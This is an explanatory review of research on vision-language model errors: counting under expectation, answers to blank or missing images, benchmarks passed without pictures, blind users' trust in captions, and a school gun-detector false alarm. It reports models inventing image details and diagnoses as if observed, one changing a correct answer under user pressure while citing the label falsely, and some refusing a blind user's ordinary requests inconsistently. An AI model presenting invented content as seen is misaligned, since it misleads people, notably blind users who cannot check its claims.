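A model that reports four legs on a five-legged puma may have failed to detect the fifth leg, or it may have encoded the leg but still answered four because pumas normally have four. Fixing the first problem requires better vision, while the second may only need a better prompt.

The most direct evidence that the visual information is present in the model comes from Vo and colleagues, who examined a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. They trained a simple classifier on the output of its image encoder to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals, and it was right 95% of the time. A classifier using the last layer of the language model was still right 89% of the time. The complete VLM was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. The information about the legs was therefore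 still present in the last layer but had almost no effect on the answer.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The five-legged pictures had been edited an extra time, and the classifier may partly have learned to spot traces of that editing instead of legs. The researchers also ran a version with four or five plain rectangles. The classifier was again nearly perfect but the VLM got only 66%, so this model was bad at using what its encoder provided even when no prior expectation could interfere.

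The pattern of errors also suggests that the models relied on expectation. In the CounterCount test, 77% of wrong answers on altered images were exactly the usual number, whereas models that just counted badly would have given a wider range of wrong numbers. Calling a parrot "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture rather than the word "parrot" must have prompted the expected number. Ma and colleagues improved a model's reading of pictures by training it only on sentences about rare but real situations. The share of questions on which it stuck to its first guess fell from 43% to 35%. Training on text can hardly have improved the model's vision, so it must have weakened the expectation or changed how the model used that expectation.

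But expectation isn't the only obstacle, since removing it still leaves many errors. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Telling the models that some images were altered also added 4.3 points, and artificially increasing their attention to the right regions added 3.3. People still scored more than 40 points higher. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered only 27% of the counting questions correctly when it had the original and altered images side by side, 12 points more than with the altered image alone.

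VLMs do seem to lack some visual skills. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* covers BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills. On counting three-dimensional blocks, where there is no usual number to fall back on, the best model got 20.5% and people got 100%. The choice of image encoder also matters, because a language model can't recover details that the encoder didn't pass on. In *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built VLMs with different encoders and checked whether each rated a false description of an image as more probable than a true one. Models with an encoder trained to match images with text made fewer errors about which objects were present, while those with an encoder known for fine detail did better on colours and actions.

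### Correcting the error with examples in the prompt

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested the two explanations against each other. They put solved examples in the prompt before the real question, such as a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "5". The examples don't change the model's weights, and a handful of pictures is unlikely to teach a model to count, so if accuracy jumps, the model probably could already count legs and had been giving the usual number instead.

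They used five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying how two objects are placed. Some of the 1,160 pictures were ordinary and some contradicted expectation. The researchers took several precautions:

- They balanced the answers in the examples wherever possible, so that a model couldn't gain by copying the most common one.
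- They mixed ordinary and unusual examples.
- They generated ordinary and unusual pictures with the same software, so that a model couldn't tell them apart by style.

With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on unusual pictures and only 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on unusual pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. This difference suggests that the examples did more than teach the models how to format an answer, which should have helped with both kinds of picture. All five model families tested at roughly 30 billion parameters improved, by 9.7 to 30.3 points on the two kinds combined.

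A second experiment supports the same explanation. The researchers found the parts of the image that the network had encoded as, for example, "peacock", and blocked them while the model was answering. This raised Gemma-4 31B's accuracy at counting legs from 41% to 59% without any examples. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less, so recognizing the animal was at least partly responsible for the wrong counts.

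Smaller models gained less from the examples, and the 8-billion-parameter model got worse at judging direction in unusual pictures. Examples helped less with animals with four or five legs than with those with fewer. For plain shapes in groups of 8 to 16, where no expectation was involved, the effect varied with the count and was sometimes negative. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that examples can bring out a skill the model already has but can't reliably strengthen a weak one.

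Examples and hints do not help every model much. Vo and colleagues had already tried giving two models one normal and one five-legged animal as examples. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 25%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and its written reasoning sometimes included doubts about whether the examples were labeled correctly. When they added a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number, but it gave other wrong numbers instead and was right only 8% of the time, which revealed a weakness at counting that its expectations had hidden.

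The evidence suggests that in large recent models, much of the error on unusual pictures comes from failing to use information the model has. But in small models, and in tasks such as counting many objects, the skill is often too weak for a better prompt to help.

Examples can also do harm. Given 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 29.4 points at counting the legs of unusual animals but lost 6.3 points on normal ones, perhaps because the examples biased it toward unusual counts. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the examples help overall only when more than about 18% of the animals are unusual, far more than anyone is likely to meet outside a laboratory. The model showed no such loss on the other four tasks.

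Long prompts with many images also use more memory and slow the model down. Someone has to choose the examples, which requires knowing beforehand what kind of oddity to expect.

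## Answers about images the model cannot see

An eagle on a pirate's shoulder is evidence against a model's context prior, but a blank picture is no evidence either way. A blank picture is equally probable whatever the scene is, so by Bayes' rule the odds are the same after looking as before. If the model answers anyway, its answer can only come from the prior. This would be acceptable if the model presented the answer as a guess, but VLMs often present it as something they found in the picture.

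### Driving questions with black images

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, introduced DriveBench, a set of 1,261 questions about 200 moments from recorded drives. They tested 12 VLMs: GPT-4o, nine open models, and two that their developers had trained specially for driving. The questions cover four tasks:

- **Perception:** what is around the car and how it is moving.
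- **Prediction:** what those objects will do next.
- **Planning:** which actions would be safe.
- **Behaviour:** how the car itself is about to steer, and how fast.

The researchers asked the questions with clear images and with 15 kinds of simulated damage, including darkness, fog, snow, water on the lens, a dead camera and motion blur. They then replaced every image with a black one, leaving the models only the text of the question. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored the answers from 0 to 100 against a correct answer. People also answered some of the multiple-choice questions.

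| Who answered | Task | Clear | Damaged | Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Perception | 35 | 35 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | Prediction | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | Planning | 76 | 75 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | Behaviour | 45 | 44 | 50 |
| People | Perception | 48 | 38 | not tested |
| People | Behaviour | 70 | 54 | not tested |

The scoring gives credit for written explanations, which people didn't have to give, so people and GPT-4o can be compared only by how much their scores changed. People did much worse with damaged images, but GPT-4o did about as well with black images as with clear ones. On the multiple-choice perception questions, it got 59.0% right with clear images and 59.5% with black ones, a difference of one question in 200.

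On prediction, four of the 12 models lost more than 35 points when the images were black, so the researchers' summary that scores stayed close to those with clear images describes GPT-4o better than it describes the whole group. A large drop isn't necessarily bad, because a model that says it can't see anything deserves credit but gets a low score. The scores don't separate honest refusals from bad guesses.

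The questions contained clues. Many named the camera that had recorded an object and the object's position in the frame, which a model can use to guess how the object is moving. Other answers came from general knowledge of roads. In one example with water over the lens, most of the models listed traffic lights and pedestrians that weren't visible in the damaged pictures. The original scene contained a red light and a cyclist, so anyone checking the answers against it might have concluded that the models could see through the water.

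Some models could detect the damage but didn't mention it unless prompted. When Xie and colleagues named the damage in the question, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points. Its answers also became more uncertain, and it sometimes answered that it couldn't tell how an object was moving, which is more useful to a driver than a confident guess.

### How typical answers reward guessing

Cars mostly go straight, and in the dataset from which DriveBench took its questions, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own movement. A program with no camera could get that score by always choosing "going straight". Training on such data also teaches a model to prefer that answer.

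Suppose a test has 100 questions about whether a car is going straight or turning. The car is going straight in 80 and turning in 20. One program always answers "straight". Model A uses the images and answers three quarters of each kind correctly. Model B gets every straight drive right but recognises only half the turns.

| | Straight (80 questions) | Turning (20 questions) | Overall | Average of the two rates |
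| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind guesser | 80 right | 0 right | 80% | 50% |
| Model A | 60 right | 15 right | 75% | 75% |
| Model B | 80 right | 10 right | 90% | 75% |

The blind guesser beats Model A overall, although it misses every turn. Averaging the success rates for the two kinds of question removes this advantage.

The same arithmetic can make losing the image look harmless. If Model B answers "straight" whenever the camera fails, its overall score drops only from 90% to 80%, but its score on turns drops from 50% to zero.

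For this reason, Xie and colleagues chose their 200 moments to give a better balance of answers. On the balanced behaviour questions, GPT-4o got 25.5% right with clear images and 24.0% with black images. Its accuracy barely fell because it was already close to the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options.

The perception questions may still have been unbalanced. LLaVA-1.5 kept answering "going ahead" whatever the picture showed, and its larger version scored 50.0% with both clear and black images. This suggests "going ahead" was the right answer about half the time. If so, GPT-4o's score of 59% was only about nine points higher than it would have got by giving that answer to every question. People scored 93%.

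### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs with no image at all, which removed even the cue that a black image gives. They wrote 200 questions that assume a picture, such as what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray", and sent them as plain text. The questions covered 20 categories, including medical scans, birds, circuit diagrams, handwriting and crowds.

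The researchers call a response a mirage if it describes a nonexistent image and expresses no doubt. GPT-5 checked whether each response mentioned a missing image or any uncertainty, and the researchers counted those that mentioned neither as mirages. The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

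The inventions were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each giving microscopic details that were correct for the tissue it named. An operator who saw only one of these responses would have no reason to doubt it.

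The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing image, 200 times each. These included a brain scan, a heart trace and a photograph of a mole. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered normal results and refusals. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Perhaps the model has learned that people who ask for a diagnosis usually have something wrong with them. The prompt also falsely stated that one image was attached, so the experiment does not show how often the model would invent a diagnosis after an ordinary failed upload.

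### Benchmark scores without the pictures

If a model can describe a missing picture, it can also take a picture test without the pictures. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six well-known benchmarks twice, with and without the images or video, and calculated what they call a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average, and 60 to 99% on individual benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

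These percentages exaggerate the problem because they don't account for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. If a model gets 70% of them right with the images, guessing by coin toss would give it a mirage score of 71%. The table therefore includes the score for random guessing. Its last row comes from *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study that used 175 medical questions that clinicians judged unanswerable without the image.

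| Questions | Model | With images | Without images | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University subjects (MMMU-Pro) | GPT-5.1 | 76% | 48% | 25% |
| Medical exams (MedXpertQA) | GPT-5.1 | 66% | 44% | 20% |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | GPT-5.1 | 62% | 44% | 20% |
| Medical questions that need the image | GPT-5 | 66% | 38% | 20% |

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1's mirage score is 63%. Counting only points above random choice, the model kept 23 of its 51 points without the images, or 45%, which is still far too much for a test of vision.

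Gu and colleagues found one source of the above-chance scores by replacing the wrong answer options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's score without the images then fell from 38% to 20%, the level of chance. The model had been getting clues from which options appeared together.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading VLMs they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model never received an X-ray, it must have got many of its correct answers from patterns in the benchmark's wording.

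GPT-4o's score on the 175 questions shows the opposite problem. Without the images, the model got only 3.4% right, far below chance, because it often refused to answer. Refusing was the right response, but ranking models by accuracy would put GPT-4o last and give a developer who wanted a higher score a reason to train it to guess.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

Test designers often check for guessable questions by telling a model that there is no image and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. They tested GPT-5.1 on the three benchmarks in the table above, adding a note that the image had been removed and an instruction to take its best guess and give a reason.

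Accuracy fell on all three. GPT-5.1 did better without the note in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, better with it in five, and equally well in two. So the usual check probably misses some questions that a model can answer without seeing the image.

The researchers suggest that a model behaving as though it had an image draws on hidden patterns in the test, while a model that treats its answer as a guess reasons more cautiously from the question. That is possible, but the experiment used only one model. It shows that the wording matters but not why, because the note also asked for a reason and so changed two things at once.

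Other wordings made the models more likely to invent image content. Telling them to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the mirage rates of most of them to 90 to 100%. The ordinary chat versions of the models detected missing images more often than the versions that developers connect to their own software, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage. Software often adds such a line automatically, so if the upload then fails, the model still receives a line indicating that an image is attached.

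### Newer models and training

OpenAI has tried to train its models not to answer questions about images they cannot see. Its results show that training can help but that the gains may not last. Its test removes the charts from questions about scientific charts and counts how often the model answers anyway. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave GPT-5 tasks with missing inputs during training and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported on two successors. All the figures are for the reasoning versions of the models.

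| Model | Answered although the chart was missing |
| --- | --- |
| o3 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% |
| GPT-5.2, flexible answer format | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, strict answer format | 89% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase in GPT-5.2 to prompts with rules such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed instead of reporting that the chart was missing. But its rate also rose when the format was flexible, so strict rules can't be the whole explanation. The two documents may report results from different versions of the test, so the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is less certain than the one between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

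GPT-5's 9% may also make the model look better than it is. The chart test closely resembles the training tasks, and GPT-5 was among the models that produced many mirages on Asadi and colleagues' more varied questions.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) reports that when the image was blank or wrong, unmodified open models still answered as if it supported the question in 45 to 88% of cases. Special training cut this to between 3 and 18%. The fault is therefore not inherent to VLMs, but a developer has to train against it and then check that it hasn't come back in the next version.

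### What this implies for clear images

None of these tests shows that VLMs ignore a clear image, and Asadi and colleagues supply good evidence that they use it. The researchers removed every MMMU-Pro question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left 428 of 1,730. With the images restored, the three models answered 67 to 73% of the remaining questions correctly.

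On the microscopy benchmark, the models originally scored 62 to 69%. On the 240 questions left after the same procedure, they scored 15 to 23% with the images, about what random choice would give. Part of this drop is expected, because the procedure also removes many of the easier questions. Even so, a model that reads university diagrams well may read microscope images badly, and the original scores would not have shown this.

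A model that is better at reading images can also be less honest when an image is missing. With the charts present, GPT-5.2 answered 88.7% of the chart questions correctly and GPT-5.1 answered 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*. But GPT-5.2 was more likely to answer when the charts were missing.

A more direct test of whether a model uses a clear image is to change the image and keep the question. Gu and colleagues did this with 40 medical questions, replacing each picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. The lower score is still well above chance, but it is poor for a model that had seemed to read the original pictures so well. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder to read.

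In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in a model's internal activity that its answer depended little on the image. They reworded questions slightly and asked each version with and without its image. For some wordings the model gave nearly the same answer both times, while for others it responded, when the image was missing, that it needed one. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to distinguish these two cases using the model's internal activity while the image was present. Given matched pairs about the same image, the best classifiers were right 92% of the time for a small model and 77% for a larger one, where guessing would give 50%.

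This suggests that a monitor might one day flag such answers, but the labels are indirect. If a model would guess "yes" without the picture and then correctly answers "yes" by looking at it, its answer is the same in both cases, just like that of a model that never used the picture.

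## Blind users and captions they cannot check

A blind user can't check a caption against the photograph as a sighted person can, so any reason to doubt it has to come from the wording, from what the user already knows, or from a second source such as touch, another app or a sighted helper.

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues ran the first evaluation of full-sentence machine captions with blind and visually impaired people. The researchers used a Microsoft captioner that predates today's VLMs and made much cruder mistakes.

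### Explaining a mismatch away

In the first part of the study, six blind Twitter users went through 14 tweets with captioned images. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned the participants that an algorithm had written the captions and that some would be wrong. Many captions also included a warning, such as "I'm not really confident, but I think..."

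In one tweet, Hillary Clinton promised to prove wrong those who think "our best days are behind us". The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reasoned that the tweet would make sense if the skateboarder was an older man. She had said she only half trusted captions and always checked a photograph with her daughter before sharing it. Yet she admitted that she would probably have retweeted this one as a picture of a skateboarder, and that her friends would have been annoyed to get a political post from her.

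A New York Times tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. Its image showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, one with an arm around the other, but the automatic caption described a person with a tennis racquet. One participant suggested that the player might be gay. Another wanted to read the article to find out what tennis had to do with it. He knew that the captioner could be wrong, but he expected a small mistake, such as calling a badminton racquet a tennis racquet.

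Much like the captioner, the participants used context to fill in a scene they couldn't make out. They took the caption as fact and fitted a story around it. They had some reason to, since people often post odd pictures with their tweets, and a mismatch between caption and tweet is only weak evidence that the caption is wrong.

### Wording that stresses possible error

For the second part, 100 visually impaired people each judged ten captioned tweets online. Four captions fitted the tweet's text well, four fitted badly and two were in between. Each person saw the captioner's confidence worded in one of four styles. When the captioner was 80% confident, two styles stressed that it was probably right ("I'm really confident that's..." or "There's an 80% chance that's..."). The other two stressed that it might be wrong ("There's a small chance I could be wrong" or "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong").

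| Average rating | Wording stressed being right | Wording stressed being wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in captions that fitted badly (out of 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Help from captions that fitted badly in understanding the image (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Help from captions that fitted well in understanding the image (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Stressing possible error made people a little more sceptical of the captions that fitted badly, all of which were at least partly wrong. Whether the warning used words or numbers made no significant difference. People's overall trust in the captions averaged 3.9 out of 5 and did not change significantly with the wording.

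MacLeod and colleagues recommend wording that stresses possible error, but the effects they found were small. Judging from the reported statistics, they also seem to have counted each person's four ratings as if they came from four different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

A bigger limitation is that a caption can fit the tweet and still be wrong. Of the four that fitted well, one described two otters as a bear and another described pasta with pesto as food with broccoli. Stressing possible error did not reduce trust in these four captions, and people found them more helpful. The warning apparently led people to rely more on their own sense of what fits. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the objects a context prior adds mostly suit the scene, so relying on that sense gives little protection against these errors.

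The warning also depended on the captioner's confidence. The captioner gave 98% confidence to a caption that described an alligator on a golf course as a horse in a field. In one of the two styles meant to stress possible error, that caption began "There's no way I'm wrong about this."

### Errors in newer assistants

Blind people now use VLMs that can answer questions about a photograph as well as describe it. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app described each photograph in one sentence and then took questions. The researchers checked its output against the photographs.

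| What the app produced | Contained false information | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First descriptions (about 550) | 8% | not reported |
| Answers to follow-up questions (549) | 22% | 11% |
| Answers to questions about text, numbers or graphics (156 of the 549) | 35% | 18% |

The one-sentence limit probably helped the first descriptions. The figures for questions exclude 77 that couldn't be answered from the photographs, the kind that tend to lead a model to invent something. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current assistants may do better.

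Many of the errors were small, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Users rated only 26 of 446 uses as slightly trustworthy or worse, although 122 answers contained false information. The low ratings mostly came from people who had discovered the error at once, by acting on the answer or asking somebody. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould. The app answered that it had none, but a friend standing nearby saw the mould.

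Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI captioning tools about household products. Some reported errors were absurd, such as green beans identified as spark plugs, but others were close to the truth. One tool identified a can of pears as peaches, to which the user's husband was severely allergic. Another user learned that a tool had named the wrong variety of lotion only when somebody pointed out the white film on her skin. The survey could not count errors that nobody noticed.

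The researchers also tested four VLMs on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people. The best, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of products in clear photographs but only 75% in those that were blurred, rotated, badly framed or otherwise flawed. Sighted people could describe nearly all of these pictures. Blind people's photographs often have such flaws, so a model's accuracy on clear photographs is a poor guide to how accurate it will be for a blind user.

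Live video lets a user move the camera during the conversation. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, tried ChatGPT's video mode with eight blind and low-vision people in and around an unfamiliar building. ChatGPT did well with clear, still views. For example, it correctly picked out the chocolate bar with the most cocoa and explained how to tilt a label to reduce glare.

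When the view was poor, ChatGPT often answered with what is typical. One woman was facing a wooden door, and ChatGPT told her that the lift should be behind it. When she asked why, it replied that it had assumed this "based on typical building layouts". Another participant asked for the ingredients of a seasoning while the list was out of view, and got a list of what such seasonings usually contain, which would be worse than no answer for someone with an allergy.

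ChatGPT also said it would speak up when something came into view, but it failed to do so. One man slowly turned a bottle, waiting for it to tell him when the label was readable. It stayed silent, so he concluded that it couldn't read the label. The same silence could lead someone walking down a corridor to think the way was clear. The app showed a warning against relying on it for navigation or safety, but the warning disappeared quickly and screen readers couldn't read it out.

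### How users check an answer

Blind users sometimes catch errors through their own knowledge. One person in the survey by Garg and colleagues noticed a mistake because the tool named a medicine she had never had. *More Than Just Access* (2026), an interview study, describes a participant whose expertise in the subject helped them spot a wrong measurement without any warning from the system. Users also check whether an object suits its surroundings, and may reject a description that puts an accordion in a kitchen. This check fails in the same scenes where a context prior misleads the model. If the kitchen really does contain an accordion, the user may reject a correct description and accept one that calls it a toaster.

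**Touch and hearing.** These work well for some things, such as the shape of a bottle. Canned pears and canned peaches feel the same.

Taking a new photograph from a different angle may reveal a label, but blind users often can't tell whether an error came from the photograph or the model. Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) tended to blame their own photography and assume the model was working properly. In the survey, only six of the 86 people felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph wasn't good enough.

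Repeating a question can help a user find an object, but it can also spoil a correct answer. A participant in the video study asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before finding it. In another exchange, ChatGPT correctly identified two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit. When the participant asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, it switched to that answer and wrongly cited the label as confirmation. She would have done better to start a new conversation and ask a neutral question, such as what was printed on the label.

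**A second app or model.** Comparing answers takes time, and it exposes an error only if the models disagree.

Asking a sighted person is usually the best check, but more than half of the people surveyed rarely or never did this for product captions.

### Whether fluent detail hides errors

A clumsy caption is often vague, oddly worded or openly unsure, which can prompt a user to doubt it. A fluent paragraph lacks these signs, and most of its details may be correct, which makes a single wrong number more believable.

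The best evidence on how blind users judge captions they cannot check comes from *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025). The researchers asked 15 blind people, some of whom could perceive light, to find unreliable claims in VLM descriptions of nine difficult images. Participants got a single description for some images and nine descriptions from three models for others, either as a list or merged into a text and summary that pointed out the differences.

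| What participants got | Claims flagged per image | Wrong claims caught, in total | False alarms, in total | Reliability rating (out of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One description | 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 5.8 |
| A list of nine | 2.2 | 42 | 17 | 4.8 |
| Differences pointed out | 2.6 | 63 | 13 | 3.9 |

When people had only one description, they flagged about one claim for every two images, even though their task was to look for errors. Their reason was a lack of detail in 13 of the 24 cases and hesitant language in five, and a detailed, confident description avoids both. One participant judged a chart description very reliable because it "sounded more factual", although it had among the most factual errors of any description in the study.

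However, clumsy captions fooled people too. One participant believed the caption about the skateboarder despite its explicit warning. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a simple object recogniser in which blind users caught only about half of its errors. Detail can also help, since a user who is told that a bottle is square can check by touch. None of these studies gave people the same error in both a clumsy and a fluent version, as a direct test would require.

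Fluency probably hides some errors, but the size of the error may matter more. A reader might doubt a caption that describes a skateboarder in a political tweet, but a dose of 200 mg seems as plausible as one of 100 mg.

Good descriptions can also lead users to trust a model too much on other tasks. One participant in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gradually stopped checking answers after many correct ones. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) recounts research in which users moved on to high-stakes uses, such as inspecting medical records, as their trust grew. But the app in the diary study was best at describing photographs, and over a third of its answers about text contained errors, so someone who learned to trust it from its descriptions of living rooms would have been overconfident in its reading of prescriptions.

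Participants clearly benefited from being told where descriptions differed, but the table overstates the benefit because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. Participants also flagged some true statements because only one model had made them. Most found the plain list too long to listen to and remember. The method also depends on the models making different mistakes. Nearly all the models that Vo and colleagues tested described a five-legged puma as having four legs, so nine descriptions of that picture would probably have agreed on the wrong number.

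### Reasons to accept imperfect answers

Many users know that their tools make mistakes and have good reasons to use them anyway. Asking a person can be slow, expensive or embarrassing. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 56% mostly preferred AI alone when personal privacy mattered most, while 54% preferred a human when safety mattered most. People also check more carefully when a mistake would matter more. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* would double-check a medicine but didn't care whether a can was Coke or Pepsi. Still, 45% of respondents to the Garg survey said they mostly relied on AI to read medication labels.

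Errors may also be rare in a narrower tool. *NaviNote* (2026), which tested a navigation aid that uses notes people have attached to places, reports one case in 605 in which a participant accepted invented information, about whom a statue depicted. Even an inaccurate answer can be useful. A passenger in the diary study got a partly wrong description of the buttons above his plane seat, but it helped him start to work out a panel he otherwise couldn't read.

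Warnings also have drawbacks. One of the six Twitter users found the confidence statements the least useful part of the captions. Another was shocked at how wrong a caption could be, but still preferred more information that might be wrong, so he could decide for himself. A third preferred less information, as long as she could rely on it. In the study by Chen and colleagues, hesitant wording made people suspicious of the description, so a developer who wants users to rate an assistant highly has a reason to remove such wording even when the doubt is justified. If every caption carries the same warning, the warning can't help users decide which captions to check.

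Refusals deny users information that they may not want to ask a sighted person for. GPT-4o often refused because the content seemed private, but it was inconsistent: it declined to read one participant's mail but read another's letter about his salary in full. It usually answered when text was too unclear to read, although a refusal would have been far more useful there than for a participant's own mail.

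## A bag of chips reported as a gun at a Maryland school

A sighted operator can catch an error that a blind user would miss, but the correction still has to reach the people about to act. On 20 October 2025, gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reported a bag of Doritos held by a student, Taki Allen, as a gun. Three officials looked at the alert and cancelled it within about two minutes. Armed police came anyway and handcuffed Allen and three other teenagers.

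The software, Omnilert Gun Detect, is an object detector, not a VLM. It searches images from a school's security cameras for people and the objects around them, and sends an alert if something looks enough like a firearm. An alert can include video and enlarged pictures of the suspected weapon, but no description of the scene.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the following timeline:

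| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a school-safety official from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over |
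| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The four students had been waiting for a ride home after football practice. WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026) describes body-camera footage of officers approaching with guns drawn and handcuffing the students. The officers found no gun.

The software misread a pose and an object, and then the principal acted on an alert that others had already cancelled. Without the principal's error, the software's mistake would have taken up a minute or two of three people's evening.

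### What the software misread

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found in a November 2025 report that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, according to The Baltimore Banner. Allen was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle. An Omnilert spokesperson also blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that it looked like a gun.

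The inspector general stressed that the software had not simply mistaken a chip bag for a threat. But *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the investigation listed the object's reflective surface among the causes, so the bag did contribute. The low light, about 40 minutes after sunset, probably did too.

This may be a case of contextual misinterpretation. People often hold a handgun near the hip with part of it showing, so a detector trained on pictures of armed people could learn to treat the pose as evidence of a gun, even when the object is unclear. But a crumpled, shiny bag in poor light might look like metal in any pose, in which case the error would be perceptual. Someone could test the two explanations by filming the same bag in a different grip, and a phone or a wallet in the same grip. The inspector general's emphasis on the hand supports the first explanation but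 doesn't prove it.

The inspector general also investigated complaints that the software targeted students of colour, and found no bias on the grounds that the software analyses a moving object, not a person's race or gender. That does not rule out bias, because a detector that never receives race as an input can still make more errors for one group, for instance if a dim camera makes a dark object harder to distinguish from a dark hand. Comparing false-alert rates between groups would provide better evidence. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which an examination of the software could not answer.

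### Who looks at an alert first

Accounts differ on who checks an alert first. The district says alerts go immediately to its own trained safety staff, who either validate them and notify the police or cancel them. Matthews says Omnilert's monitoring staff review each alert that meets a set threshold before passing it to the school system.

Matthews's version is probably more complete. The inspector general found that the district set aside $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service, and that this service had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. So there seem to be two rounds of human review, the first by Omnilert's staff, and the district's statement describes only the second. An Omnilert reviewer probably looked at Allen's bag and forwarded the alert, as the students' lawsuit alleges. The reviewer wasn't necessarily careless, because someone who has to forward anything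 that could be a gun will forward some things that aren't.

In December 2025, a system from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a Florida middle-school student who was holding a clarinet like a rifle, according to press reports. The company's reviewers passed the alert on, and the school went into lockdown until police established that the object was a clarinet. As at Kenwood, the way the student held the object seems to have mattered. But the ZeroEyes reviewers didn't catch the error, whereas at Kenwood the second group of reviewers did, and their correction was missed.

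### How the principal missed the cancellation

The district sends alerts and cancellations to principals for awareness only. Its central safety office decides whether to notify the police, and a principal with concerns is supposed to contact that office. But 15 people received the notification that evening, five in the school system and ten in the police department, and any of them could have made a phone call.

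The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The cancellation had gone out as a separate message. The inspector general found that a user zooming in on the student's hand on a phone screen could overlook the cancellation. The principal's own account roughly matches this finding. The principal watched the video, tried to reach safety staff, spoke to the police, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

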